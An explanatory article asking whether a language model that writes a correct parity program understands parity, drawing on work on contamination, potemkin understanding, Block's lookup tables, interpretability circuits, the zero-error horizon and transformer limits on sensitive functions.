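# Can writing correct code show that a language model understands a task? Parity, familiar problems and training-data contamination

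## What is the parity task, and why is it used to test language models?

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits (0s and 1s) contains an odd or an even number of 1s. By the usual convention, the answer is 1 for odd and 0 for even. Computer scientists have studied parity since at least the early 1960s, and researchers now use it to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

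These models can write a correct parity program on request, but they can also misjudge a very short string. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, gives the wrong answer for 11000. The model may understand parity but make mistakes when it applies the rule. Or it may have only reproduced one of the many parity programs in its training text, in which case the program is not a sign of understanding.

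### The rule, the program and the machine

The string 11000 has two 1s, so its parity is 0. The string 1101 has three, so its parity is 1. Nobody needs the full count to get there. It is enough to start from 0, read the string from left to right, and switch between 0 and 1 at each 1. For 11000 the running value goes 1, 0, 0, 0, 0; for 1101 it goes 1, 0, 0, 1. The last value is the answer. In the programming language Python:

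```python
def parity(s):
    p = 0
    for c in s:
        if c == "1":
            p = 1 - p
    return p
```

The line `p = 1 - p` turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Many programmers would write `s.count("1") % 2` instead, which counts the 1s and takes the remainder after division by 2. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses the notation x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ for the parity of the bits x₁ to xₙ, where a ⊕ b ("exclusive or") is the remainder when a + b is divided by 2.

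The same procedure can be described as a machine with two states, "even" and "odd". The machine starts in "even", changes state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. It needs only one bit of memory, however long the string is. *TEL'M* (2024) proposes a way to test language models and uses parity as its worked example. It counts the set of strings with even parity among the simplest nontrivial regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise.

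### Why it makes a sharp test

The string 11000 has parity 0. Changing any one bit gives 01000, 10000, 11100, 11010 or 11001, all of which have parity 1. The *sensitivity* of a function at a string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the function's output. Parity has sensitivity n at every string of length n, which is the maximum possible.

Majority vote is less sensitive than parity to single-bit flips. The majority in 11000 is 0, and only flipping one of the three 0s changes it. In 00000, no single flip changes the majority. Averaged over all 32 five-bit strings, sensitivity is 1.875 for majority and 5 for parity. The gap widens with length because parity's average sensitivity equals the string length n, while majority's grows only about as fast as the square root of n.

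Because parity is highly sensitive, it can't be predicted from only part of the input. Someone who sees that a five-bit string starts with 1110 knows that the majority is 1 but knows nothing about the parity, because the last bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) explains that functions with low sensitivity can be approximated by combining functions that each depend on only a few bits. Parity can't be approximated this way, so a system that has picked up some statistical regularity in the input, without following the procedure, will do no better than chance.

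Half of all strings of any given length contain an odd number of 1s, so blind guessing scores 50 percent on average. A model that miscounts by two also gets the right answer. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can compute parity. Getting all 32 five-bit strings right is much stronger evidence, because a guesser would manage it only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

Parity is also convenient for testing. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, included it among four tasks whose difficulty they could set by choosing the size of the problem. They generated 100 random strings at each of twelve lengths, from 2 bits to 500, and computed the correct answers with a simple program. There are more than a quadrillion possible 50-bit strings, so a random one is almost certainly new to the model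 even though the task is familiar. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a study of whether a model's confidence is a guide to its correctness, uses parity because it is "mechanistically easy but practically hard".

### Why it is famous

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied an early kind of neural network and proved that it can compute parity only if at least one of its intermediate units is connected to every input bit. This result is closely related to the point about partial clues. Many people later blamed the book for a long decline in neural network research.

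Parity became famous again in circuit complexity, the study of how many logic gates a computation needs. In the early 1980s, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, showed that when a circuit has a fixed number of layers, the number of gates it needs to compute parity grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. Johan Håstad later strengthened this to an exponential lower bound and received the 1994 Gödel Prize for the work.

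Engineers use parity to check for errors in transmitted messages. The sender adds one bit to each message so that the total number of 1s is even. If noise flips any single bit, the total becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error. Two flips cancel out and go undetected. Parity is also a common exercise for beginning programmers because it is short and easy to check.

So solutions to parity are easy to find on the web. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) write in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* that standard implementations of well-known algorithms appear in thousands of open-source repositories and almost certainly in the training data of every model they tested. They give no count for parity, but it can be solved in one line of Python, so its solutions are probably no rarer than those for the graph algorithms they had in mind.

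### How a language model meets the task

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Software first divides the text into pieces called *tokens*, and where it makes the cuts matters for parity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023, have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits (Singh and Strouse, 2024), whereas Meta's original LLaMa, of 2023, split numbers into single digits. A tokenizer of the first kind, working from the left, would cut 11000 into 110 and 00. The network would then receive two symbols instead of five bits, and to work out the parity it must have learned that the first symbol represents a string with two 1s.

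The *training data* is the text from which the network learned. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 17 percent of which were code. The *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing was added to that data. A problem first published after the cutoff cannot be in the training data, which matters to anyone who builds a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with known answers used to compare models. The benchmark of Maveli and colleagues, for instance, has 599 problems. Each requires a program that carries out a named algorithm, and the program passes if it prints the expected output when run on a test input.

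Language models produce answers one token at a time. Each token comes from one run of the network, called a *single pass*. If the prompt allows only the answer, the model has to compute the parity of the whole string in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, can do this in principle if it has at least two layers.

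Testers can make the parity task easier for a model in two ways. One is to allow *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each later pass can use the steps already written. For 11000 it might write the running state after each bit (odd, even, even, even, even) and take the last word as its answer. The other is to allow *tool use*, in which the model uses other software for part of the work. It could write the Python function above, have a computer run it on 11000, and report the result. Sato left tools out of the test to measure the model itself, and adds that a model with access to a calculator can still make mistakes, because it may do a small sum unaided and get it wrong. A parity score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these aids the tester allowed.

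### Three ways to come by a program

A model may produce a correct parity program by recitation, retrieval or synthesis. Maveli and colleagues draw this distinction for code in general.

*Recitation* is reproducing a stored text nearly word for word. A model that recites might output the parity function from a popular tutorial, including its variable names and comments. *Retrieval* is rebuilding a known solution from what the model has stored, in wording that need not appear in its training data. For example, a model can write a parity function in Rust for a list of true and false values, even if it was never trained on that exact function, because it has stored the idea of a loop that flips a bit.

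*Synthesis* means deriving a solution from the problem statement without a stored solution to that problem. A model whose training data contained no parity programs would have to work out that a program needs to track only whether the count is odd, which takes one bit of memory.

Recitation fails when the stored text is missing. Retrieval gets worse the more the form of the request differs from what the model saw in training, and synthesis may fail on problems that are really new. When they succeed, however, all three can produce the same five or six lines of code, so a reader can't tell from the code which one the model used.

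### A test that went wrong in 2020

In July 2020, a user of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, asked how well GPT-3 would do at parity. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's newest model, and people were finding that it could pick up a task from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt. The user proposed a rule, 1 if the number of 1s is even and 0 if it is odd, and gave seven worked examples. Another user tried the task, putting spaces between the digits to get around the way GPT-3 cut text into tokens. The essay *GPT 3*, on experiments begun in June 2020, blames this tokenization for needlessly poor results on a variety of tasks. The second user reported that GPT-3 could not do the task even with the spaces. The model mostly copied the previous line and gave about equal probability to 0 and 1, and the user concluded that it was not counting parity at all.

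But the examples contradict the stated rule. The string 1101 has three 1s, so its answer under the rule should be 0, but the example gives 1. The other six examples also break the rule and follow the usual convention, in which the answer is 1 when the number of 1s is odd.

This undermines the test. A model that counted perfectly and followed the stated rule would have got all seven wrong, judged by the examples. A model that counted perfectly but could not tell whether to follow the rule or the examples might well have put even odds on 0 and 1, as would a model with no grasp of parity. The reply does not include the prompt, so the contradictory rule may not have been in the prompt, and the copying does suggest that the model was not counting. The conclusion was probably right, but even odds alone could not have established it.

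The second user later added that people were getting better results from GPT-3 by rewriting problems as multi-step procedures, and that this might also work for parity. Another early user invented a notation for processing the digits in pairs and reported that the model almost got it right. This was chain of thought before the term was in common use. Many current models write such steps without being asked.

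### Stating, writing and applying

The person who posted the question correctly worked out the parity of seven strings, the longest of them twelve bits, but then wrote the rule down backwards. This was surely a slip, but it shows that someone who plainly knows what parity is can apply the rule correctly and still misstate it. With language models, writing the program is a third ability, separate from stating the rule and applying it.

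One sentence can state the parity rule, and a few lines of syntactically correct code can implement it. Both stay the same for every string, so a model that has stored them once has them for strings of any length. Applying the rule is different because it requires *execution*, which here means working out the output of a rule or program on a given input without running it on a computer. Execution takes more work as the input grows. A 500-bit string takes 500 steps if the model goes bit by bit, and a single mistake is enough to reverse the answer.

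A benchmark that runs the model's program on a computer and checks the output tests only whether the model can write the program, because the computer executes it. A prompt that asks for the parity of 11000 and allows no other output tests whether the model can execute the task itself. A model could answer correctly for all 32 strings of that length without being able to write any Python.

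## What would count as understanding a task?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what understanding is, so they differ widely on how much a correct parity program shows. On a behavioural view, a model understands parity if it can use the idea correctly in many ways, such as explaining it, applying it to new strings, finding examples and coping with changes to the rule. On a mechanistic view, a model understands parity only if its network internally carries out a general procedure. Sceptics hold that no amount of success with text is enough.

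### Levels of understanding

Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, proposed a behavioural definition of what it means to understand an algorithm. They assume that anyone who knows an algorithm has some stored representation of it, and they measure understanding by what the person or machine can do with that representation, whatever its internal form. Their scale has five levels. The table gives their examples for Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, next to similar questions about parity.

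| Level | What it takes | GCD | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get simple inputs right | Compute GCD(24, 15) | Give the parity of 1101 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show the steps on a given input | Compute GCD(462, 948), showing each step | Give the running value after each bit of 11000 |
| 3. Representation | Write code or unambiguous instructions | Write a GCD function | Write a parity function |
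| 4. Exemplification and explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 | Find an eight-bit string on which the running value changes exactly three times |
| 5. Extrapolation and counterfactual reasoning | Work out what happens when the algorithm or the input changes | If x > y, does GCD(2x, y) always take more divisions than GCD(x, y)? | Does reading the string from right to left ever change the answer? |

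A parity program belongs to Level 3, but Reid and Vempala define Level 3 to include Levels 1 and 2, so writing the program isn't enough to reach it. They count all three levels as shallow learning because a hard-coded script could pass them. Level 1 requires correct answers only up to some limit on memory and time, and the limit can be low. A model that was right on every string of up to four bits but wrong on 11000 would still pass Level 1.

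They tried the scale on 34 students from algorithms courses. Each student answered five questions, one per level, on either Euclid's algorithm or the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network of pipes. They kept the 23 students (13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students) who said they understood the algorithm and had answered at least half of the questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and its 2024 successor GPT-4o each answered 60 randomised versions of the questions.

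The students' scores fell steadily from Level 1 to Level 5, as expected if the levels form a hierarchy, but the models' scores did not. All three models were nearly perfect at writing code and did worse at working through an example of moderate size, while the students did better on the example than on the code. A student who can write the program can probably also run the algorithm by hand, but that inference is less reliable for these models.

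Reid and Vempala suggest that the models had seen a great deal of code for such well-known algorithms. Their code question probably added to the effect, because in the randomised versions they blanked out a key part of an existing program and had the model fill it in, which is easier for a model that has stored the code.

Overall, GPT-4 did nearly as well as the doctoral students, who clearly beat it only at Level 5. The models did worse than this comparison suggests on one Level 4 question, which required a network on which Ford-Fulkerson uses exactly six paths. Six of the nine students drew six separate paths side by side, and the other three did not try. None of the models' networks needed six paths. GPT-3.5 also tried to refute a true statement about GCDs with a "counterexample" in which both sides equaled 2.

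Reid and Vempala respond to the objection that the models' successes could still be pattern matching. They say the evaluation questions contained random numbers, so the exact questions were almost certainly new and the model had to make some nontrivial transformation to answer them. This is a good reply for Levels 1 and 2, but it doesn't help with Level 3, because a GCD program is the same whatever numbers it runs on. Reid and Vempala also decline to conclude that GPT-4 understands algorithms better than undergraduates do, since their sample was small and the students may have been tired.

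### Defining a concept and failing to apply it

School exams contain only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams still work because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Suppose that everyone who gets parity wrong makes one of four mistakes: counting the 0s, swapping the two answers, looking only at the last bit, or taking the majority. The string 100 has parity 1, and all four mistakes give 0, so a person who answers 1 without guessing has understood parity. But a language model may make mistakes that no person makes, so it could be right on 100 and wrong on 11000.

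Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X be the set of strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that marks each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct one. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that every incorrect human interpretation differs from f\* on at least one of them. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone but differs from f\* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

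They tested this with 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone was a correct definition. Seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to use it:

| Task | Average potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
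|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate there, so that a score of 1 means chance. The models classified well above chance, but far worse than you would expect from their definitions.

In another test, each model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged its own output in a separate query. On the same doubled scale, inconsistency averaged 0.22 across nine models, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, since DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 but had one of the two highest error rates at editing.

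In an automated version, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and then graded the answers. The rate was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model that rejects its own right answer has also misunderstood something. This reasoning holds only if none of the disagreements come from slips, such as misreading a question or making an arithmetic mistake.

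One objection is that a correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. A teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before giving credit for it. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer tests that required correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that models that passed them did only modestly better on further questions. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but scores from people who took the same test would be more convincing. Some of the answer keys are also debatable. The material on psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model that disagrees with the experts' label may have read the post differently without misunderstanding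 the bias.

A deeper problem with the definition is that one wrong string makes f differ from f\*, so a model that misjudges a single 500-bit string does not count as understanding parity. Most people would misjudge some 500-bit strings too. They still count as understanding parity only because the set of human interpretations includes their misunderstandings but not their lapses of attention. If models' lapses are also excluded, an error alone is not enough to show a potemkin.

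### Lookup tables

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for handling the characters. Even if the answers were perfect, the person would still understand no Chinese. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means.

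Parity is a poor example for this kind of sceptic. Understanding the word "dog" may require some contact with dogs, but parity is about symbols, so a model that receives the bits has all the information there is about the case. Reid and Vempala make this point about algorithms in general, which formal languages can represent completely.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, and his argument applies to parity. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Their machine looks up the conversation so far in the list and types the next line. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse as well as a person.

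A parity table is a small version of this machine. A table covering every string of 1 to 20 bits has 2²¹ − 2, or 2,097,150, entries. It is right on all of those strings but fails at 21 bits, where it has no entries. The two-state machine stores no strings and works on strings of any length. Tests that stop at 20 bits can't distinguish the two.

So perfect answers over a limited range do not show how a system produces them. Testing is still useful, though, and language models need not be lookup tables. Block's programmers can make a bigger table for any longer test if they know the length in advance, but a model's size is fixed before the tester chooses the strings. A table of all strings up to 50 bits would need about 2.25 quadrillion entries, some 150 times the number of tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3, so a model that did well on random 50-bit strings could not be looking up whole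 strings.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The parity table's behaviour does reveal its lack of understanding once someone tries a 21-bit input. The argument is harder to apply to Block's own machine, because its list covers the whole test.

Block accepted that a machine could be intelligent. He expected that such a machine would have general mechanisms for learning and problem solving, and that its intelligence would then be its own. But he refused to credit a machine with intelligence for repeating what other people had worked out. He described a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of the man's own ability. Similarly, if a model recites a parity program from a tutorial,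 the program is good evidence that the tutorial's writer understood parity, but not that the model does.

Having a general rule instead of a table may not be enough either. A lamp that turns on at one press of a button and off at the next computes the parity of the number of presses for as long as it works, but nobody thinks it understands parity. Block held that his machine lacked the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, though he admitted that he could not say much about what this richness was. Levels 4 and 5 of Reid and Vempala's scale are one way to specify it, since a lamp can't explain parity or say what would happen if the rule were different.

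### Looking for the procedure inside

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to see how it hangs together, and they look for structures in networks that do this job. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the network has one internal representation for many different descriptions of the same thing.
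- *State-of-the-world understanding*: it connects such representations into facts, and in some cases updates them as things change.
- *Principled understanding*: it has a compact procedure that produces the right answers for a whole class of inputs, in place of a stock of memorised cases.

Principled understanding is the kind that matters for parity. The main example is a 2023 experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 55 + 71, the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on all other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

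Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. It turns each number a into an angle, a/113 of a full circle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A sum greater than 113 goes past the full circle, so it has the same angle as its remainder. Neighbouring numbers have similar angles and are easy to confuse, so the network does the same calculation at five different frequencies and combines the results. Only the correct answer scores highly at all five. The researchers switched off parts of the network to measure separately how well this circuit and the memorised examples performed.

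Parity is addition modulo 2. In the same picture, each 1 is a half turn, and the answer depends on which way the pointer faces at the end. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models use a related method, representing numbers along a helix and adding by rotating it. So this kind of method is not limited to tiny networks trained on one task.

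Finding a representation is not enough, because the network might not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the representation and watching the output. Beckmann and Queloz describe such a test on Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. When researchers changed its internal record of a disc from black to white, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. For parity, researchers would find where a model stores "odd so far", switch it to "even so far" halfway through a string, and see whether the final answer flips.

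### Two circuits in real models

Closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code is much like parity because the model has to keep count. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied this task in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. After `print(str(str(str(123`, for example, the model should produce four closing parentheses, which these models' tokenizers treat as a single token. Every model was perfect when the line needed one or two closing parentheses. Most did badly with three or four, and all the GPT-2 models scored 0 percent with four.

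Rai and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Each head pushes the output towards some tokens and away from others. CodeLlama-7b has 1,024 of them. Only 34 reached 70 percent accuracy on any version of the task, and 27 of those did so on one version only. A single head did so on all four. It was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 percent. (The head had the easier test, since it only had to favour the right one of four tokens.)

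In GPT-2 XL, Rai and colleagues strengthened the ten most reliable heads by multiplying their output by at most 2. Accuracy with three and four parentheses rose from 0 to about 100 percent without further training. So the model already contained parts that could produce the correct answer, which they call "sound mechanisms", but less reliable, "faulty" ones had outweighed them.

The word "sound" is a bit too strong here. A head could qualify with 70 percent accuracy on two of the four versions, and even the best head was shown to work at only four depths of nesting, which a table with four entries could also handle. The models are also small and old, and Rai and colleagues warn that their artificial test lines may have exaggerated the gains.

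Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One pathway estimates the sum, which Beckmann and Queloz give as about 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answers 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

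Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic in a single pass. If so, a clear account of the parity rule is no evidence that a model follows the rule when it judges 11000. This is a problem for behavioural tests that give marks for explanations. It does not count against the model's addition, which gets the right answer by an unusual method. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the computation may involve more than the two pathways.

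### Why understanding comes in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. General procedures, rough rules of thumb and memorised text work in parallel on the same output, with little central control. They cite a 2025 experiment by Merullo and colleagues that partly separated these mechanisms. Removing the weights that matter only for a few specific inputs suppressed verbatim recitation and factual recall but left logical reasoning largely intact. They also cite work on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but other mechanisms outweigh it when the premises sound absurd.

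This makes it hard to give a yes or no answer to whether a model understands a task. Before the intervention, GPT-2 XL contained attention heads that handled parentheses reliably, yet it got every hard case wrong. It already understood the task if understanding only requires having a general procedure somewhere inside the model. If the procedure also has to control the output, GPT-2 XL came to understand the task only as the researchers turned up the multiplier, and no particular setting is an obvious place to draw the line.

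The line between a table and a rule is also blurred. A model whose tokenizer splits digits into groups of up to three could store the parity of each of the 14 possible binary groups and combine those parities with the two-state rule. This method would be part table and part rule, and it would work for strings of any length. A model might also have a procedure that works reliably for ten bits but fails at thirty. It is more useful to ask how wide a range of inputs the procedure covers and how often it, rather than another mechanism, determines the model's answer.

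Beckmann and Queloz also borrow psychology's distinction between *crystallized* and *fluid* understanding. A circuit formed in training is crystallized understanding, which the model can use but no longer revises. Fluid understanding is the ability to find the principle behind a new kind of problem on the spot. A model could have crystallized understanding of parity and still have poor fluid understanding.

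### Competence and performance

People also know rules that they apply unreliably. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says when tired, distracted or short of memory. On this view, a model that gives a wrong answer for 11000 may still know the rule and have failed only in performance.

In a parity task, a few slips can hide the fact that someone knows the rule. Suppose a person follows the correct rule but makes a mistake on each bit with probability p, flipping when they should not or failing to flip when they should. Two mistakes cancel out, so the chance of a correct answer on n bits is (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2. If they slip on one bit in a hundred, that chance is 95 percent for 5 bits, 68 percent for 50, and 50 percent for 500, which is the same as guessing.

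The distinction between competence and performance can excuse any failure unless there is independent evidence of the competence. Block treats a capacity as something that shows itself only under certain internal conditions, so a paralysed person can still have the capacity to reply intelligently. Anyone who claims that a model has a capacity should therefore be able to name the conditions under which it would answer correctly, and produce them. Rai and colleagues did this for parentheses by strengthening a few attention heads, which made the errors disappear. A person who loses count in a long string can usually get it right with a pencil and a second try.

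Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but they still see a difference, because people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. The length of the input also matters. A mistake on a 500-bit string is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand parity, since anyone can lose track, but five bits are easy to remember. If a student had time to check and still kept getting 11000 wrong, a teacher would doubt that the student understood the rule, even if the student could recite it perfectly. Whether the same doubt is fair to a model depends on what goes wrong when it has to answer in a single pass.

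## Why can a model write a parity program and still misjudge a short string?

A model can write a parity program without running it. But to judge 11000 without writing out intermediate steps, it has to apply the rule in a single pass, and training rarely produces a transformer that does this reliably.

### The zero-error horizon

Sato found the error on 11000 while measuring what he calls the *zero-error horizon*, the largest problem size up to which a model gets every instance right. To compute it, a tester fixes the model, the task and the prompt. Let Tₙ be the set of all problems of size n or smaller, and let C be the set of problems that the model answers correctly. Then

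ZEH = max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }.

For parity, the size of a problem is the length of the string. The tester gives the model every one-bit string, then every two-bit string, and so on, stopping at the first length with an error. The string that the model got wrong is called a *limiter*, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

Sato asks for the answer alone. The multiplication prompt, for example, is "Answer with only the integer." Sato also specifies *greedy decoding*, in which the software always picks the token to which the network gives the highest probability. This makes the test repeatable but hides how close the decision was. A network that gives the wrong answer a probability of 51 percent fails just as one that gives it 99 percent does.

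GPT-5.2 was right on all 30 strings of one to four bits but wrongly answered 1 for 11000, so its horizon for parity is 4. Its horizon for multiplication was 126, because it gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. Its horizon for balanced parentheses was 10. It misjudged a string of 11 parentheses, which can't be balanced because 11 is odd. The chat version of GPT-5.2 often made a similar parenthesis mistake in January 2026 even when it reasoned first, but Sato reports no such test for 11000. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may well have longer horizons.

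### How much one wrong string shows

GPT-5.2 got all 30 short strings right, which a guesser would do about once in a billion attempts, so it was not guessing on those. It also had not misunderstood the rule in any of the usual ways. A model that went by the first bit, the last bit or the majority would have wrongly answered 1 for the string 11, and a model that counted the 0s would have wrongly answered 0 for the string 1.

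The horizon doesn't measure how the model did on the other 31 strings of five bits. If GPT-5.2 got them all right, its accuracy at that length was 97 percent. A model with a 99 percent chance of being right on each string, independently of the others, would have only a 54 percent chance of getting all 62 strings of up to five bits right. Sato acknowledges that the measure is unstable, but regards this as an advantage in an alarm for safety-critical uses, where a single careless mistake can be fatal.

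The horizon also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Sato tried five multiplication prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, the horizon ranged from 26 to 43. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which measures how far models can count, sets the boundary at the length where a model stops giving exact answers most of the time, which is steadier than the position of the first error. With fewer measurements, this boundary moved by a median of one or two lengths, while the first error moved by a median of four and an average of twelve. For parity, the threshold would have to be well above one half, since guessing is right half the time.

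Two explanations fit GPT-5.2's record equally well. The model may have stored the answers for short strings, or it may have a general procedure that it sometimes applies incorrectly. Testing it on random eight-bit strings could show which is right. A model that had only stored answers for shorter strings would have to guess and would score about 50 percent, while one that followed the rule but got one bit in a hundred wrong would score about 93 percent.

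Sato sees signs in multiplication that larger models rely more on rules. Qwen2.5-32B answered 1006 for 34 × 29, which is 986. The last digit is right, but the answer is 20 too high, as if the model had made a mistake in carrying. The share of errors that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, rose from 58 percent in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 90 percent in the largest. The larger models' accuracy also depends less on how often a multiplication appears in web text.

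Parity errors offer no such clue, because the only possible wrong answer is the other bit. Sato calls the answer for 11000 "in some sense reasonable" and counts it as evidence of rational reasoning, but a random guess could have produced the same mistake. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the error either. If GPT-5.2 groups digits in threes, as GPT-4 did, it receives 11000 as two tokens, but it also receives every four-bit string as two tokens, and it got all of those right.

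### Why a single pass is hard

Michael Hahn proved the first limits on how well a transformer's attention heads can handle parity in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). He began with a simplified design called *hard attention*, in which each head takes information from only one position.

The proof constructs strings that any such transformer must get wrong. It first fixes a few input bits to values that attract the heads of the first layer, so that they draw on only a few positions. It then fixes a few more for the second layer, and so on. If the string is long enough, the output then depends on only a small, fixed number of the remaining bits. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings. The argument is close to the one Furst, Saxe and Sipser had used for circuits.

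Real language models use *soft attention*, in which each head takes a weighted average over many positions. The weights add up to 1, so in a long string most bits get very little weight. Hahn showed that the effect on the output of changing one symbol then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the string's length. But in parity, changing one bit has to reverse the answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022) point out in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that such a transformer could still be right on every string, though with probabilities only just above or below one half.

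### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak then built one. They chose the weights by hand, with two layers and a special marker in front of the string at position 0. For 11000 it works like this:

1. A head in the first layer averages over all six positions, including the marker. Two of them hold a 1, so the average is 2/6.
2. The network compares this count with the number of each position. Only position 2 matches, and the network puts a mark there.
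3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even positions. The network subtracts the second result from the first. The mark is at an even position, so the difference is negative, and the answer is "even".

The averaging makes the difference tiny. For 11000 it is at most 2/36 in size, so the network gives "odd" a probability of at least 48.6 percent. For a 999-bit string with an odd number of 1s, the probability of "odd" would be at most 50.00005 percent. The answers are still right, which Chiang and Cholak confirmed on random strings of up to 1,000 bits. They also showed that *layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales the values inside a network, can raise the confidence as high as one likes, but only if a small constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero is set to zero.

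The design unrealistically requires every position to have access to the total length of the string. Most language models process text from left to right, so an early position has no access to what comes later. Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed this requirement with a four-layer construction that uses ordinary soft attention and no layer normalisation.

They also proved that one layer with one head is not enough to compute parity. For strings of length n, the average sensitivity of such a network grows at most as fast as the square root of n, while parity's is n. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) extended the limit to several heads. If a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials) turns the attention layer's output into the answer, the number of heads multiplied by the function's degree must grow in proportion to the length of the string. These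 limits can't explain the error on 11000, because large language models have dozens of layers.

### Why training rarely finds it

Although a transformer that computes parity exists, Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on parity did not learn it. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which should reduce the error a little. On most tasks, a network that has learned part of the solution does a bit better than one that has learned nothing. But a network that takes account of every bit except one still gets parity right only half the time, so learning part of the solution does not reduce the error.

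Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, found a further obstacle. They proved that a transformer whose output is sensitive to every input bit is also sensitive to small changes in its own weights. Their measure, *average direction sharpness*, is the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance in a random direction. If the outputs are +1 and −1, then for long strings and very small movements the sharpness is at least

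(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a term that is small for wide networks. For parity this ratio is 1 at every length. For majority it is about 1/√n, which approaches 0.

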